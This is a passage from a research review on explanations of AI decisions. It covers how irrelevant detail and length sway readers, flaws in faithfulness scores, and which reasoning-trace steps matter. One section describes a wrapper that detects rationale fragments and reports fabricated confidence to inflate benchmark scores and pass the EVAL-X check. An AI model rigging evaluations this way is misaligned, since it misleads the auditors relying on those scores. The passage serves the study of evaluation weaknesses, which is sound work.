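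Expertise probably matters too, but these experiments provide little direct evidence about it. The alien tasks deliberately made everyone a beginner, and most of the other participants were members of the public. A new concept should take less time for someone who already knows it, so the figure of five to eight seconds per concept may not apply to a credit analyst reading about credit. Lage and colleagues also excluded about six in ten of their recruits, mostly for failing the practice questions, which could hide some of the difficulty. Many were probably rushing, but others may have found even the practice explanations too hard.

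An explanation's format can also affect how well people use it. Anik and Bunt (2024), in *Supporting User Critiques of AI Systems via Training Dataset Explanations*, showed 39 people information about an automated hiring system's training data, either as a story or as questions and answers. The format affected what people criticized, how accurate their criticisms were and how useful they found the explanation. A study that compares a short explanation with a long one can therefore give a misleading result if one is also better organized.

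## Does irrelevant detail mislead readers?

Suppose the lender writes to the applicant with 8 points: "We approved your loan because you have a high income and no past default. You applied online, and you have had the same phone number for six years." The second sentence is true, but neither fact in it earned any points. It might still do harm:

- It could take up attention that the reader needed for the income and the credit record.
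- The reader could assume that the phone number counted, because the letter mentions it.
- Two weak facts could make the two strong ones seem less decisive.
- The letter could seem more convincing just because it is longer.

Psychologists have studied all four effects, mostly with lessons, school grades and court cases rather than AI. "Irrelevant" here means unhelpful for the reader's task, so what counts as irrelevant depends on the reader. For example, the single point for the home is of little use to the applicant, but it was what the auditor wanted to know.

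### Interesting facts that get in the way

Researchers in education call interesting but irrelevant material in a lesson "seductive details". In 1998, Harp and Mayer reported four experiments in which students read a text about how lightning forms. Some students got a version with seductive details added, such as facts about people struck by lightning. These students remembered fewer of the main ideas and thought of fewer solutions to problems that required those ideas.

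Harp and Mayer concluded that irrelevant details lead readers to organize a text around the wrong subject. Moving the details to the end of the text reduced the damage, and putting them at the beginning made it worse. Highlighting the main ideas did not reliably help, which counts against distraction as the explanation.

*Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse* describes a similar problem in sports forecasts. People who thought about details of a game before predicting the winner gave less weight to information that was useful for that prediction. The research rules out inattention and fatigue as causes, and suggests that the details influenced the forecasts because they were fresh in people's memory.

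If loan letters work the same way, the phone number would do less harm at the end of the letter than at the start. But Harp and Mayer's students had to learn and remember a complicated process, whereas an applicant can reread a short letter.

### Explanations with facts the AI did not use

Some question-answering systems explain an answer by picking out sentences from the text they searched. In *F1 is Not Enough!*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020) examined systems that combine facts from two Wikipedia articles, and found that their explanations can include sentences unrelated to the system's answer ("unused facts"). The explanations can also leave out sentences that the system used ("silent facts"), so the answer may not appear anywhere in the explanation.

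Schuff and colleagues built two new models to reduce these faults. The "select and forget" model picks out the relevant sentences, blanks out the rest and answers from what remains. The "penalty" model has an extra term in its training that encourages answers and explanations to fit together. To measure the fit, the researchers remove sentences and see whether the answer changes:

FARM(k) = c_rel(k) / (1 + c_irr(k))

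Here c_rel is the share of answers changed by removing up to k sentences from the explanation, and c_irr is the share changed by removing up to k other sentences. A high score means the answers depend on the explanation and little else.

| Measure | Earlier model | Select and forget | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences in the explanation that human annotators also chose | 78.0% | 78.8% | 66.8% |
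| Annotators' sentences that the explanation included | 85.3% | 85.5% | 93.3% |
| Answers found outside the explanation | 11.6% | 1.5% | 6.9% |
| FARM, removing up to four sentences | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

Forty people then judged whether 25 answers were right. Each person saw answers and explanations from one of the three models or from the human annotators. Compared with the earlier model, the select-and-forget model increased the share of correct judgments by 9.2% and the penalty model by 10.8%. With both new models, people also mistook wrong answers for right ones less often.

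Schuff and colleagues' results give little support to their expectation that unused facts confuse people. Of the three models, the penalty model gave explanations with the most sentences that annotators thought unnecessary, yet people were best at judging its answers. They also took the longest to judge them. This pattern would make sense if surplus sentences slowed readers down and missing sentences caused their mistakes.

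It is only a hint, because there were about ten people per model and the models differed in several ways at once. The annotators marked the sentences that support the right answer, so a sentence they thought unnecessary may be one that the model used to reach a wrong answer. Seeing that sentence could help people catch the mistake.

### Does weak evidence dilute strong evidence?

Irrelevant facts can also change how much weight people give to relevant ones. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, describe earlier experiments by Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley in which people predicted a student's grades from how many hours the student studied. People made more moderate predictions when they also learned an irrelevant fact, such as how many plants the student kept. Psychologists call this the dilution effect.

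Tetlock and Boettger tested whether people resist the effect when they expect to justify their judgments. They told 160 students that a student called Robert studied either 3 or 31 hours a week, and asked them to predict his grade average. The average at their university was about 3.0. Some of them also read facts that at least 80% of an earlier group had rated as useless for predicting grades, for example that Robert was cheerful or had never dated anyone for longer than two months. Half of the 160 students expected an interview about their reasoning.

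The table shows how far the predictions were from 3.0, on average.

| Information about Robert | No interview expected | Interview expected |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of study only | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Hours of study and useless facts | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Hours of study and useful facts that agree | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Hours of study and useful facts that disagree | 0.18 | 0.08 |

Useless facts pulled the predictions towards the average, most strongly among people who expected an interview. Those people also made bolder predictions than the others when they had more good evidence, so caution alone doesn't explain the effect. They seem to have looked for meaning in everything. One decided that Robert's short relationships were a sign of emotional instability, and another that his cheerfulness showed he was superficial. A second task, in which participants estimated how likely a patient was to be a child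 abuser, gave similar results.

This would be worrying for AI explanations, since loan officers and doctors often have to justify their decisions. But Highhouse, Freier and colleagues (2022), in *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction*, ran the grade task with 796 people, using a plan registered in advance, and found no evidence of dilution. Their result deserves more weight than Tetlock and Boettger's comparison without interviews, which had only 20 people in each group. It concerns only the basic effect, so dilution may still occur among people who expect to justify themselves. Researchers have also reported dilution in a variety of other tasks, according to *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect*.

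Peters and Rothbart argue in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect* that irrelevant facts work by changing how well a person fits a category, which could make results vary. Someone who studies 31 hours a week may seem less like a typical hard-working student if they also often play tennis, and more like one if they wear thick glasses, even if glasses have nothing to do with grades. On this account, irrelevant details in the lender's letter could make the main reasons seem weaker or stronger, depending on what those details bring to mind.

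### Do readers assume that every fact matters?

Another explanation of dilution relies on Grice's maxim that speakers should be relevant. If an experimenter mentions that Robert is cheerful, people may assume that cheerfulness has something to do with grades. Igou and Bless (2005), in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, tested this idea with descriptions of a product. Useless facts diluted people's judgments as usual, but not when people had been given reason to doubt that all the information was relevant.

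Kemmelmeier reanalyzed their data in *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?* (2007) and found at most weak support for this explanation. Igou defended the original conclusion in *Additional thoughts on conversational and motivational sources of the dilution effect* (2007) and criticized Kemmelmeier's alternative, which attributes dilution to people's motives.

Madsen, Hahn and Vorms (2017), in *The dilution effect*, tried to remove the experimenter's influence by presenting the facts as part of a court case. They analyzed the answers of 185 people, who rated how likely it was that the defendant, Siem, had attacked a man who later died. All then read that Siem had threatened the victim. Some also read that Siem took long strides and liked bright clothes. Among people who read only about the threats, the average rating rose by 7 to 9 points out of 100. Among those who also read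 the useless facts, it rose by 5 points when the information had no named source and fell by 1 point when it came from witnesses.

Madsen and colleagues take this as evidence that dilution does not depend on the rules of conversation. However, people also expect witnesses in court to say relevant things, so participants may have assumed here too that what they were told was relevant. The witness who described Siem's clothes was also unreliable, which could have cast doubt on the whole case.

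A second experiment makes this more plausible. A hundred people estimated how convinced a jury would be. After a reliable witness described the threats, useless testimony from an unreliable witness lowered the average estimate from 72 to 64. When the unreliable witness described the threats and the reliable one gave the useless testimony, the useless testimony made no significant difference.

The dispute affects how an explanation should be written. If readers are misled because they assume that everything in a letter is relevant, the lender could keep the phone number and say it did not affect the decision. If dilution has another cause, that disclaimer might not help, and the lender would do better to leave the phone number out.

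In the interviews about credit scores described earlier, most participants took the features mentioned in a counterfactual to be the most important ones, as this account predicts. This is the closest evidence from AI explanations, but those features were relevant to the question the counterfactual answered, so the interviews don't show how people interpret a fact that has no bearing on the decision.

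### Do longer explanations seem better?

In 2008, Weisberg and colleagues gave people good and bad explanations of psychological findings, some with a statement about the brain that added nothing to the argument. The statement did not impress neuroscience experts, but students and members of the public found explanations that included it more satisfying, especially the bad ones. It also made the explanations longer, so the study doesn't show whether people were responding to the neuroscience or the length.

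Later experiments did not support a related finding, that pictures of brains make an article more convincing. In 2013, Michael and colleagues reported ten attempts to replicate it with nearly 2,000 people. When they combined their data with the original results, the pictures had little or no effect.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, cite psychological research in which people preferred longer and more detailed explanations. They point out that developers often train language models on human preferences, which would make the models' responses longer.

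Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, directly varied the length of explanations. They asked 179 people to estimate how likely it was that a language model had answered a question correctly. Some answers came with a long explanation, typically of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, some with a short one of 24 to 34 words, and some with only a statement of about nine words, such as "I am sure that the answer is A." Short explanations increased people's confidence in the answer compared with the bare statement, and long explanations increased it further.

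The researchers also measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones, by calculating how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. People scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with bare statements, and a statistical test favored there being no real difference between the two. The models' internal confidence scores, which participants did not see, reached 75–78%.

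The explanations in the experiment sounded sure, fairly sure or unsure regardless of how confident the model was, which made the task harder than it would normally be. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's confidence, people distinguished right from wrong answers better than they had with the models' ordinary explanations. An accurate "I am not sure" therefore seems to help in a way that extra length does not. However, the longer explanations contained more reasoning rather than irrelevant facts, so the study shows the effect of length, not of irrelevant detail.

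Kim and colleagues gave 308 people difficult factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer that either did or didn't include an explanation. When the answer had no links to sources, adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. Agreement with wrong answers was high even without an explanation because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

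People rated the justification 5.5 out of 7 whether the answer was right or wrong. An explanation also made them less curious. When a right answer came without sources, 28% said they were likely to ask a follow-up question if it had an explanation, compared with 71% if it didn't.

In some cases, detail helped people spot mistakes. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the chatbot answered that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People relied less on wrong answers with contradictory explanations than on wrong answers with no explanation. A shorter explanation might have left out the numbers that showed the answer was wrong.

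### Reasoning traces and arguments on both sides

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared several kinds of explanation for problems that readers could not easily check. They gave each of 125 high school graduates eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. A language model, DeepSeek R1, had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned a 25-cent bonus for every correct judgment.

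Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answers. Another also saw the model's full reasoning trace, and a third saw a summary of the trace in under 250 words. The last two groups saw text that a different model wrote afterwards. One of these groups saw an argument that the answer was right, and the other saw arguments for and against it.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall | False trust |
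|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 52% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 75.0% | 58% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 47% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. The figures for accepting wrong answers can be calculated from other percentages in the paper. The paper also lists them directly, with slightly different values, including 54.2% for people who saw only the answer and 54.0% for those who saw the trace.

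In Palod and colleagues' study, traces raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and acceptance of wrong ones by about two, or not at all if we use the values the paper lists directly. People shown traces also judged as many answers correctly as people shown arguments on both sides. Palod and colleagues are therefore unfair to traces when they call both traces and one-sided arguments "persuasive but not informative", on the grounds that they make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are right. The description fits one-sided arguments a little better, since they raised acceptance of wrong answers by about five points, but they also raised acceptance of right answers by 14.

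Palod and colleagues also state that traces and one-sided arguments increased false trust compared with no explanation. But in their own figures, false trust was highest among people who saw only the answer. They suggest that those people knew too little to tell right answers from wrong ones. However, the researchers assigned people to groups at random, so the other groups probably knew no more.

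Presenting arguments on both sides reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most, from 53% to 47%. The idea is promising, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the difference amounts to about six judgments. The paper reports no significance tests. It also describes this as the only format that helped people both accept right answers and reject wrong ones, but summaries did both too, by smaller margins.

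The best format may depend on what the reader knows. Among people who thought they could solve a problem with more time, those who saw arguments on both sides judged the most answers correctly (64.0%). Among people who said they could not solve it, those who saw the full trace did best (58.9%), compared with 56.7% for arguments on both sides and 46.7% for the answer alone.

The most informative comparison for surplus detail is between full traces and summaries. The paper's sample trace includes repeated checks of the same step and a discussion of how to format the answer, which the summary omits. If such material misled people, those who saw summaries should have judged more accurately, but they did slightly worse (56.2% correct compared with 60.4%). The difference could easily be due to chance, and summaries also omit useful steps, but the result provides no evidence that the surplus detail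 did harm.

Participants were poor judges of what helped them. They said that one-sided arguments had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for traces, even though the model that wrote the arguments had never seen the trace. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers but judged only 56% correctly, compared with 67% when they found it unhelpful.

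### Which harms have evidence from AI explanations

The effect of length on confidence has the best support, because Steyvers and colleagues varied length and little else. There is also some evidence that irrelevant detail takes up readers' time and attention, since extra lines slowed people down in the experiments with alien meals. The evidence for dilution, and for the claim that readers assume every fact matters, comes mainly from research on grades, products and court cases. Psychologists in that field still disagree about the causes, and the largest replication found no effect.

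None of the four AI studies in this section added irrelevant facts to an otherwise identical explanation. Lai and colleagues came closer in the movie review experiment described earlier, when they grayed out words that other people had considered irrelevant. This helped people catch the AI's mistakes in one set of reviews but not in the other. However, the grayed-out words had influenced the model, unlike a phone number that earned no points.

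A better test would give some applicants the two reasons their loan was approved and others the same reasons with the phone number added. A third group would get the two reasons plus text, as long as the phone number detail, about how the lender awards points. Researchers could then ask everyone whether the loan would still be approved after a pay cut, and check whether the phone number led to more wrong answers than the added length alone would explain.

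## Do sufficiency scores measure what they claim to?

Testing explanations on people is slow and expensive, so researchers often use computed scores to compare explanation methods. Two common ones are the *ERASER* scores described earlier. Sufficiency is the confidence a model loses when given only the rationale (lower is better), and comprehensiveness is the confidence it loses when the rationale is removed (higher is better). Researchers still apply both to language models. For example, *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses them to study how removing some of a model's attention layers affects its explanations.

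Both scores assume that a model's confidence in a text with words removed shows which words mattered in the full text. If that assumption is wrong, ranking explanation methods by their scores cannot show which content is sufficient.

### Confidence in unfamiliar text

Suppose a model is 95% confident that this review is positive: "The plot drags, but the acting is superb and I loved every minute." An explanation method picks "superb" and "loved" as the rationale. To test it, a researcher deletes everything else and gives the model "superb loved". Confidence falls to 70%, a sufficiency score of 0.25. The score doesn't show whether confidence fell because the deleted words contained evidence the model used, or only because "superb loved" is unlike any review the model was trained on.

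In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) point out that changing the text certainly changed the confidence of the one trained model being tested, but people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. When text is unlike that data, the model's answers depend partly on things nobody meant to explain, such as the random numbers training started from.

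Their example is a model trained to judge single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with a mask, a marker for a missing word. The mask never appeared in the training for this task, so the model's confidence that the mask is positive is close to arbitrary. If that confidence is 90%, then "superb", at 95%, seems to add only 5 points. If another training run leaves the mask at 20%, the same word seems to add 75.

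Unfamiliar inputs can also push a model towards one particular answer. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a model correctly labels "tumor". Blacking out irrelevant parts of the image changes the model's answer to "healthy", although the tumor is still visible.

The same problem can make a rationale look better than it is. Hase and colleagues tried a crude method that scores random selections of words and keeps the best one. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, its average sufficiency score was −0.015, meaning the models were slightly more confident when given the fragments than when given the full text. They then trained new models on fragments as well as full texts, and the same method scored 0.154, a worse result. The search had probably picked fragments on which the original models'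 erratic confidence happened to be high, though the score may also have changed because the new models rely on different words.

The retraining even reversed the ranking of two well-known methods. Anchors scored better than LIME on the original models (0.12 against 0.20) but worse on the retrained ones (0.31 against 0.27).

### Raising the scores without better explanations

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, show how to exploit this weakness deliberately. They put an existing model inside a program that works as follows:

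1. A detector judges whether the input is a full text, a rationale by itself or a text with its rationale missing.
2. If it is a full text, the original model answers as usual.
3. If it is a rationale, the program reports 100% confidence in the label that goes with it.
4. If the rationale is missing, the program reports 0% confidence in that label.

Suppose the original model is 70% confident that a review is positive, and 40% confident without the rationale, so comprehensiveness is 0.30. With the program around it, the model is still 70% confident that the full review is positive, but its confidence without the rationale drops to zero, and comprehensiveness rises to 0.70. Fragments are fairly easy to detect because they look so unlike real reviews.

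The table gives some of the results. It uses the *ERASER* sign for sufficiency, so lower is better.

| Task and method | Comprehensiveness before | After | Sufficiency before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Movie reviews, LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Yes-or-no questions, attention | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.01 | −0.16 |
| Yes-or-no questions, LIME | 0.09 | 0.73 | −0.08 | −0.26 |

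On these two tasks, the models' performance on full texts did not change. On two others it fell by at most 1.5 points out of 100, presumably because the detector mistook some full texts for fragments. The trick raised the comprehensiveness of even random words from 0.10 to 0.75 on a reading task, where the best real method scored 0.31 without it.

A developer would have to cheat to do this, so the result doesn't make honestly obtained scores worthless. The altered system really does lose all confidence when the rationale is missing, so its scores are correct. But they measure how it handles fragments, which has no bearing on how it classifies a full review.

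Hsia and colleagues also defeated a proposed safeguard called EVAL-X. It gives the rationale to a separate model, trained on texts with random words missing, and checks whether that model predicts the right label. It is meant to catch rationales that merely encode an answer, for example by picking a period for every positive review and a comma for every negative one. For each review, Hsia and colleagues picked the ten words most typical, in the training data, of the original model's answer. The separate model predicted the right label from these words 83.7% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the original model on full reviews. That was close enough to pass, although the researchers had chosen the words without looking at how the original model reached its answer.

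### What counts as a good score

Even a score that measures what it should is hard to interpret by itself. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two tiny models that add up weights for four features. The weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in one model, and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the other. Each model's list of weights is a perfect explanation of it.

To calculate comprehensiveness, Edin and colleagues remove the features one by one, starting with the largest, and average the total loss after each step. With the more even weights, the total losses are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, which average 0.75. With the less even weights, they are 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1, which average 0.90. The model that relies on fewer features gets the higher score, although neither explanation could be improved.

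Edin and colleagues therefore work out the lowest and highest scores that any ordering of the features could get, and report where the actual score falls between them:

normalized score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Both perfect explanations now get 1. Real models also differ in their highest possible score. On the same texts, it averaged 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 could be nearly perfect for the first but rather poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found 11 studies at leading venues that had compared models without such an adjustment. In their own tests, adjusting the scores changed which models appeared to have the most faithful explanations.

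Another way to judge a score is to compare it with the score for random words. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, trained models on one kind of review and tested them on others. For a model trained on Yelp reviews, the comprehensiveness of the attribution method DeepLift rose from 0.16 on Yelp to 0.23 on movie reviews. It would be odd for explanations to improve on less familiar text, and the score for random words rose by the same amount, from 0.12 to 0.19, so the model was probably just more sensitive to missing words on movie reviews.

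### ICE and the comparison with random words

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, turn this comparison into a statistical test. They first calculate how much of the model's confidence a rationale preserves:

retention = (s(r) − s(∅)) / (s(x) − s(∅))

Here s is the model's confidence in its original answer, x is the full text, r is the text with only the rationale left, and ∅ is an empty text. In their example, a model is 78% confident that "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" is positive, 72% confident given only "gorgeous" and "seductive", and 50% confident given an empty text. Retention is (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79.

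They then draw 50 random sets of words, each the same size as the rationale. If the rationale scores better than 46 of them, its win rate is 92%. A method no better than chance would have a win rate of about 50%.

Finally, they repeat the test but replace the rest of the text with words from other texts instead of deleting it, avoiding words that hint at a label. In the example, retention drops to 0.39 and the win rate to 68%.

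Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models on four English tasks. They ranked the words by attention or by gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to each word, and kept the top 20%. When they deleted the other words, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and ranking method had win rates below 50%, which they describe as worse than random. In some cases the gradient method had picked "a" instead of words like "gorgeous". However, half of those win rates were between 45% and 50%, which could easily be due to chance.

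The method of removing words sometimes changed the verdict. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, attention had a win rate of 86% with deletion and 43% with replacement for one model, but about 77% with both methods for another. Switching methods moved only 5 of the 28 attention results across Basu and Chakraborty's 55% threshold for positive evidence.

The best removal method depends on the model. Hase and colleagues compared five methods on BERT and RoBERTa, and found that masking words or hiding them from the network's attention hurt accuracy least. Both models originally learned language by filling in masked words. GPT-2 did not, and when Basu and Chakraborty masked words in its input, the win rate for attention was 13%, compared with 60% when they deleted the words.

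The number of words kept matters as well. The table shows win rates for GPT-2 on German reviews.

| Share of words kept | Attention | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47.2% | 54.5% |
| 20% | 52.7% | 46.2% |
| 30% | 57.0% | 49.7% |
| 40% | 61.7% | 47.1% |
| 50% | 66.6% | 42.0% |

A researcher would prefer the gradient method when keeping a tenth of the words, but would prefer attention by a wide margin when keeping half.

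ICE has problems too. For GPT-2 on French text with a fifth of the words kept, the paper reports a win rate for attention of 15.8% in one table and 49.0% in another, without explaining the difference. The test is also weak for single decisions. Basu and Chakraborty tried four explanation methods on BERT with five datasets, and in 17 of the 20 combinations no individual rationale was significantly better than random. But they compared each rationale with only 100 random sets and corrected for testing up to 500 texts. With 500 texts, no rationale can count as significant unless about 50 of them beat all their random sets, so many rationales may be good even when none is significant.

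### Do better scores mean better understanding?

Even an accurate score may not measure whether an explanation helps anyone. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, asked 75 people to judge the answers and explanations of 15 question-answering systems. Ten were real entries on a public leaderboard, and the researchers made up the other five, including one that gave right answers with random facts as explanations.

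They compared the leaderboard's scores with people's ratings, using a correlation that is 1 when both rank the systems identically. Most of the correlations were below 0.5. The correlation between the main score and the ratings also fell over time and sometimes became negative, which fits Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. The decline could be noise, since only five people rated each of the ten real systems. These scores measure overlap with facts that people had marked, so the study is a warning about computed scores in general, not direct evidence about sufficiency.

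*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of measuring faithfulness by setting it in advance. The researchers generated wavy curves and hid a peak or a valley in each. A simulated AI labelled a curve "Class A" if it contained the peak and "Class B" if it contained the valley. The rest of the curve had bumps of similar size, so people needed the explanation, a colored band marking the part of the curve the AI had supposedly used. For some people, the band covered the right region exactly. For others, the researchers shifted it to cover only 85%, 70% or 55% of that region.

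The 200 participants practiced on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's label for 20 more. Guessing would give 50%.

| Correct share of the explanation | Predictions that were right | People who could name the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Correctness clearly mattered, since people did significantly worse at 70% than at 85%, but a further drop to 55% made no meaningful difference. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, because the data fit anything from no loss to a loss of 15 points. Even with a perfect explanation, only 23 of 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right.

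People judged their own understanding poorly. Those given 55% correct explanations made predictions that were close to guessing, yet 37% of them agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those given perfect explanations.

Baer and colleagues did not test any of the scores computed by deleting words, and shifting a band is only one way for an explanation to be wrong. But their result limits what even a perfect score could show, because readers may not benefit from a method that is only slightly more faithful than another, especially if both are poor. They also describe two earlier studies that compared explanation methods on images and found no clear link between computed scores and how well people performed, though people could often solve those tasks by looking at the images alone.

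### Which repairs work

The best-supported fix for unfamiliar text is to train the model on fragments from the start, as Hase and colleagues did. For every training text, they added a copy with most of the words removed at random. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average across six datasets, but it made models up to 22.9 points more accurate on fragments and almost erased the differences between removal methods. However, only people who can train the model can use this fix.

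*F-Fidelity* (2024) instead fine-tunes a model (trains it a little further) before testing its explanations, and reports better results than earlier scores. Basu and Chakraborty object that this measures how faithful an explanation would be if the model could handle cut-up text, while an auditor needs to know how faithful it is to the model people actually use.

Sridhar and colleagues leave the model unchanged and correct its outputs. Their program adjusts the model's scores for masked inputs so that its answer matches the one it gave for the full input. For a model with two possible answers, the program needs only six adjustable numbers. With this correction, LIME and SHAP explanations got better sufficiency scores on brain scans. The improvement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the program learns to preserve the original answer when parts of the input are missing, and sufficiency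 measures almost the same thing.

None of these repairs is designed to stop a developer who builds a system to score well. An auditor who suspects this would have to inspect the system itself.

### What a score can still show

The scores can still expose bad explanations if they are used carefully. If a rationale does no better than random words under several removal methods, we have little reason to believe that it shows what the model relied on. The scores can also show consistent differences between explanation methods. Chrysostomou and Aletras tested 18 combinations of training and test data, and in every one a method that combines attention with gradients beat random words and all the other methods on both scores.

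The unfamiliar-text problem also largely disappears for the two-network models described earlier, because their second network was trained on rationales. However, the selector may still signal its answer through the text it selects.

Researchers also have to choose a score that suits the explanation's purpose. Shanklin and colleagues give the example of a refused loan applicant with four problems. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the model's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure, based on Shapley values, that would split the 4 equally between the first two problems, giving them 2 each. A lender that gives two reasons would then cite the late payments and the inquiries.

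The same two reasons, late payments and inquiries, would get the highest sufficiency score, because on their own they account for 5.5 points, more than any other pair. Comprehensiveness would be higher for late payments and heavy credit use, because fixing those two removes 7 points, while fixing the first pair removes only 5.5. Comprehensiveness is the better guide here for an applicant who wants to improve or correct their record. If the lender had the wrong figure for credit use, an applicant told only about late payments and inquiries would have no reason to check it.

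## Which steps of a language model's reasoning belong in its explanation?

Many language models write a reasoning trace before they answer. The trace is in plain language and usually runs from the first plan to the last check, often in more than a hundred sentences. Because the model writes the trace itself, the text may omit what actually produced the answer or include steps that had no effect on it. Anyone who turns a trace into an explanation therefore has to decide which steps to keep.

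### What companies show users

Most users of the leading commercial models never see a full reasoning trace. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) compared what seven companies showed users in their chat products as of March 2026. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed only a summary of the reasoning, while DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the raw trace.

The same comparison lists Anthropic as giving raw traces to software developers, but Anthropic tells developers in its documentation that they never receive the raw trace, only a summary, and that many of its models omit even the summary by default. Anthropic's 2025 page *extended thinking* gives preventing misuse as a reason for the summaries and adds that customers pay for the full trace, not for the shorter text they see.

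Developers using OpenAI's API also have to request a reasoning summary, according to documentation quoted on the company's forum in *Why Does Reasoning Summaries Do This?* Anyone who runs OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss models can read the whole reasoning trace, but OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises developers not to show it to end users.

Someone who sees only a summary cannot tell which steps it left out or whether those steps mattered. Researchers with access to full traces have developed several ways to find out which steps matter.

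### Resampling from one sentence onward

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, use this problem as a case study: how many digits, or bits, does the base-16 number 66666 have when written in base 2? A shortened trace might read:

1. The number has five base-16 digits.
2. Each base-16 digit takes four bits, so the answer should be 20.
3. Let me check this by converting the number to decimal.
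4. 66666 in base 16 is 419,430.
5. That is more than 2¹⁸ (262,144) and less than 2¹⁹ (524,288).
6. So the number has 19 bits.

The first answer is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in base 2, which takes only three bits.

One way to find the important sentences is to stop the model after each one, make it answer immediately and see when the answer changes. Here the model would probably keep answering 20 until sentence 4 or 5, so the calculation would appear to be the important step. But the model did that calculation only because it had decided in sentence 3 to check its answer.

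Bogdan and colleagues therefore let the model finish its reasoning. They run it 100 times from just after a sentence, and 100 times from just before it, so that the model writes a new sentence in its place. They ignore runs in which the new sentence means much the same as the original, then compare the final answers:

importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ]

Here p(A) gives the probability of each final answer when the model keeps sentence Sᵢ, and p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) gives the probabilities when it writes a sentence Tᵢ with a different meaning. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

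D_KL[P ‖ Q] = Σₐ P(a) · ln( P(a) / Q(a) )

A sentence's importance is zero when the final answers have the same distribution with and without it. Suppose that when the model keeps sentence 3, 90% of runs end in 19 and the rest in 20, but when it writes something else, only 30% end in 19 and the rest in 20. The importance of sentence 3 is then 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.1), or about 1.03. Once the model has decided to check, it can check in other ways, such as writing out each digit in base 2. If 88% of runs still end in 19 without sentence 4, its importance is only about 0.002.

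The researchers applied the method to a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. They chose ten hard mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each, with an average length of 144 sentences. When they forced the model to answer early, calculations appeared to matter most. When they resampled, plans and expressions of doubt, such as "Wait", mattered more than calculations or recalled facts.

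Resampling fits the view that an explanation should include what made the difference. In the example, it would select sentence 3 and could leave out the conversion to decimal. A reader would then learn why the model changed course, but not why 19 is correct.

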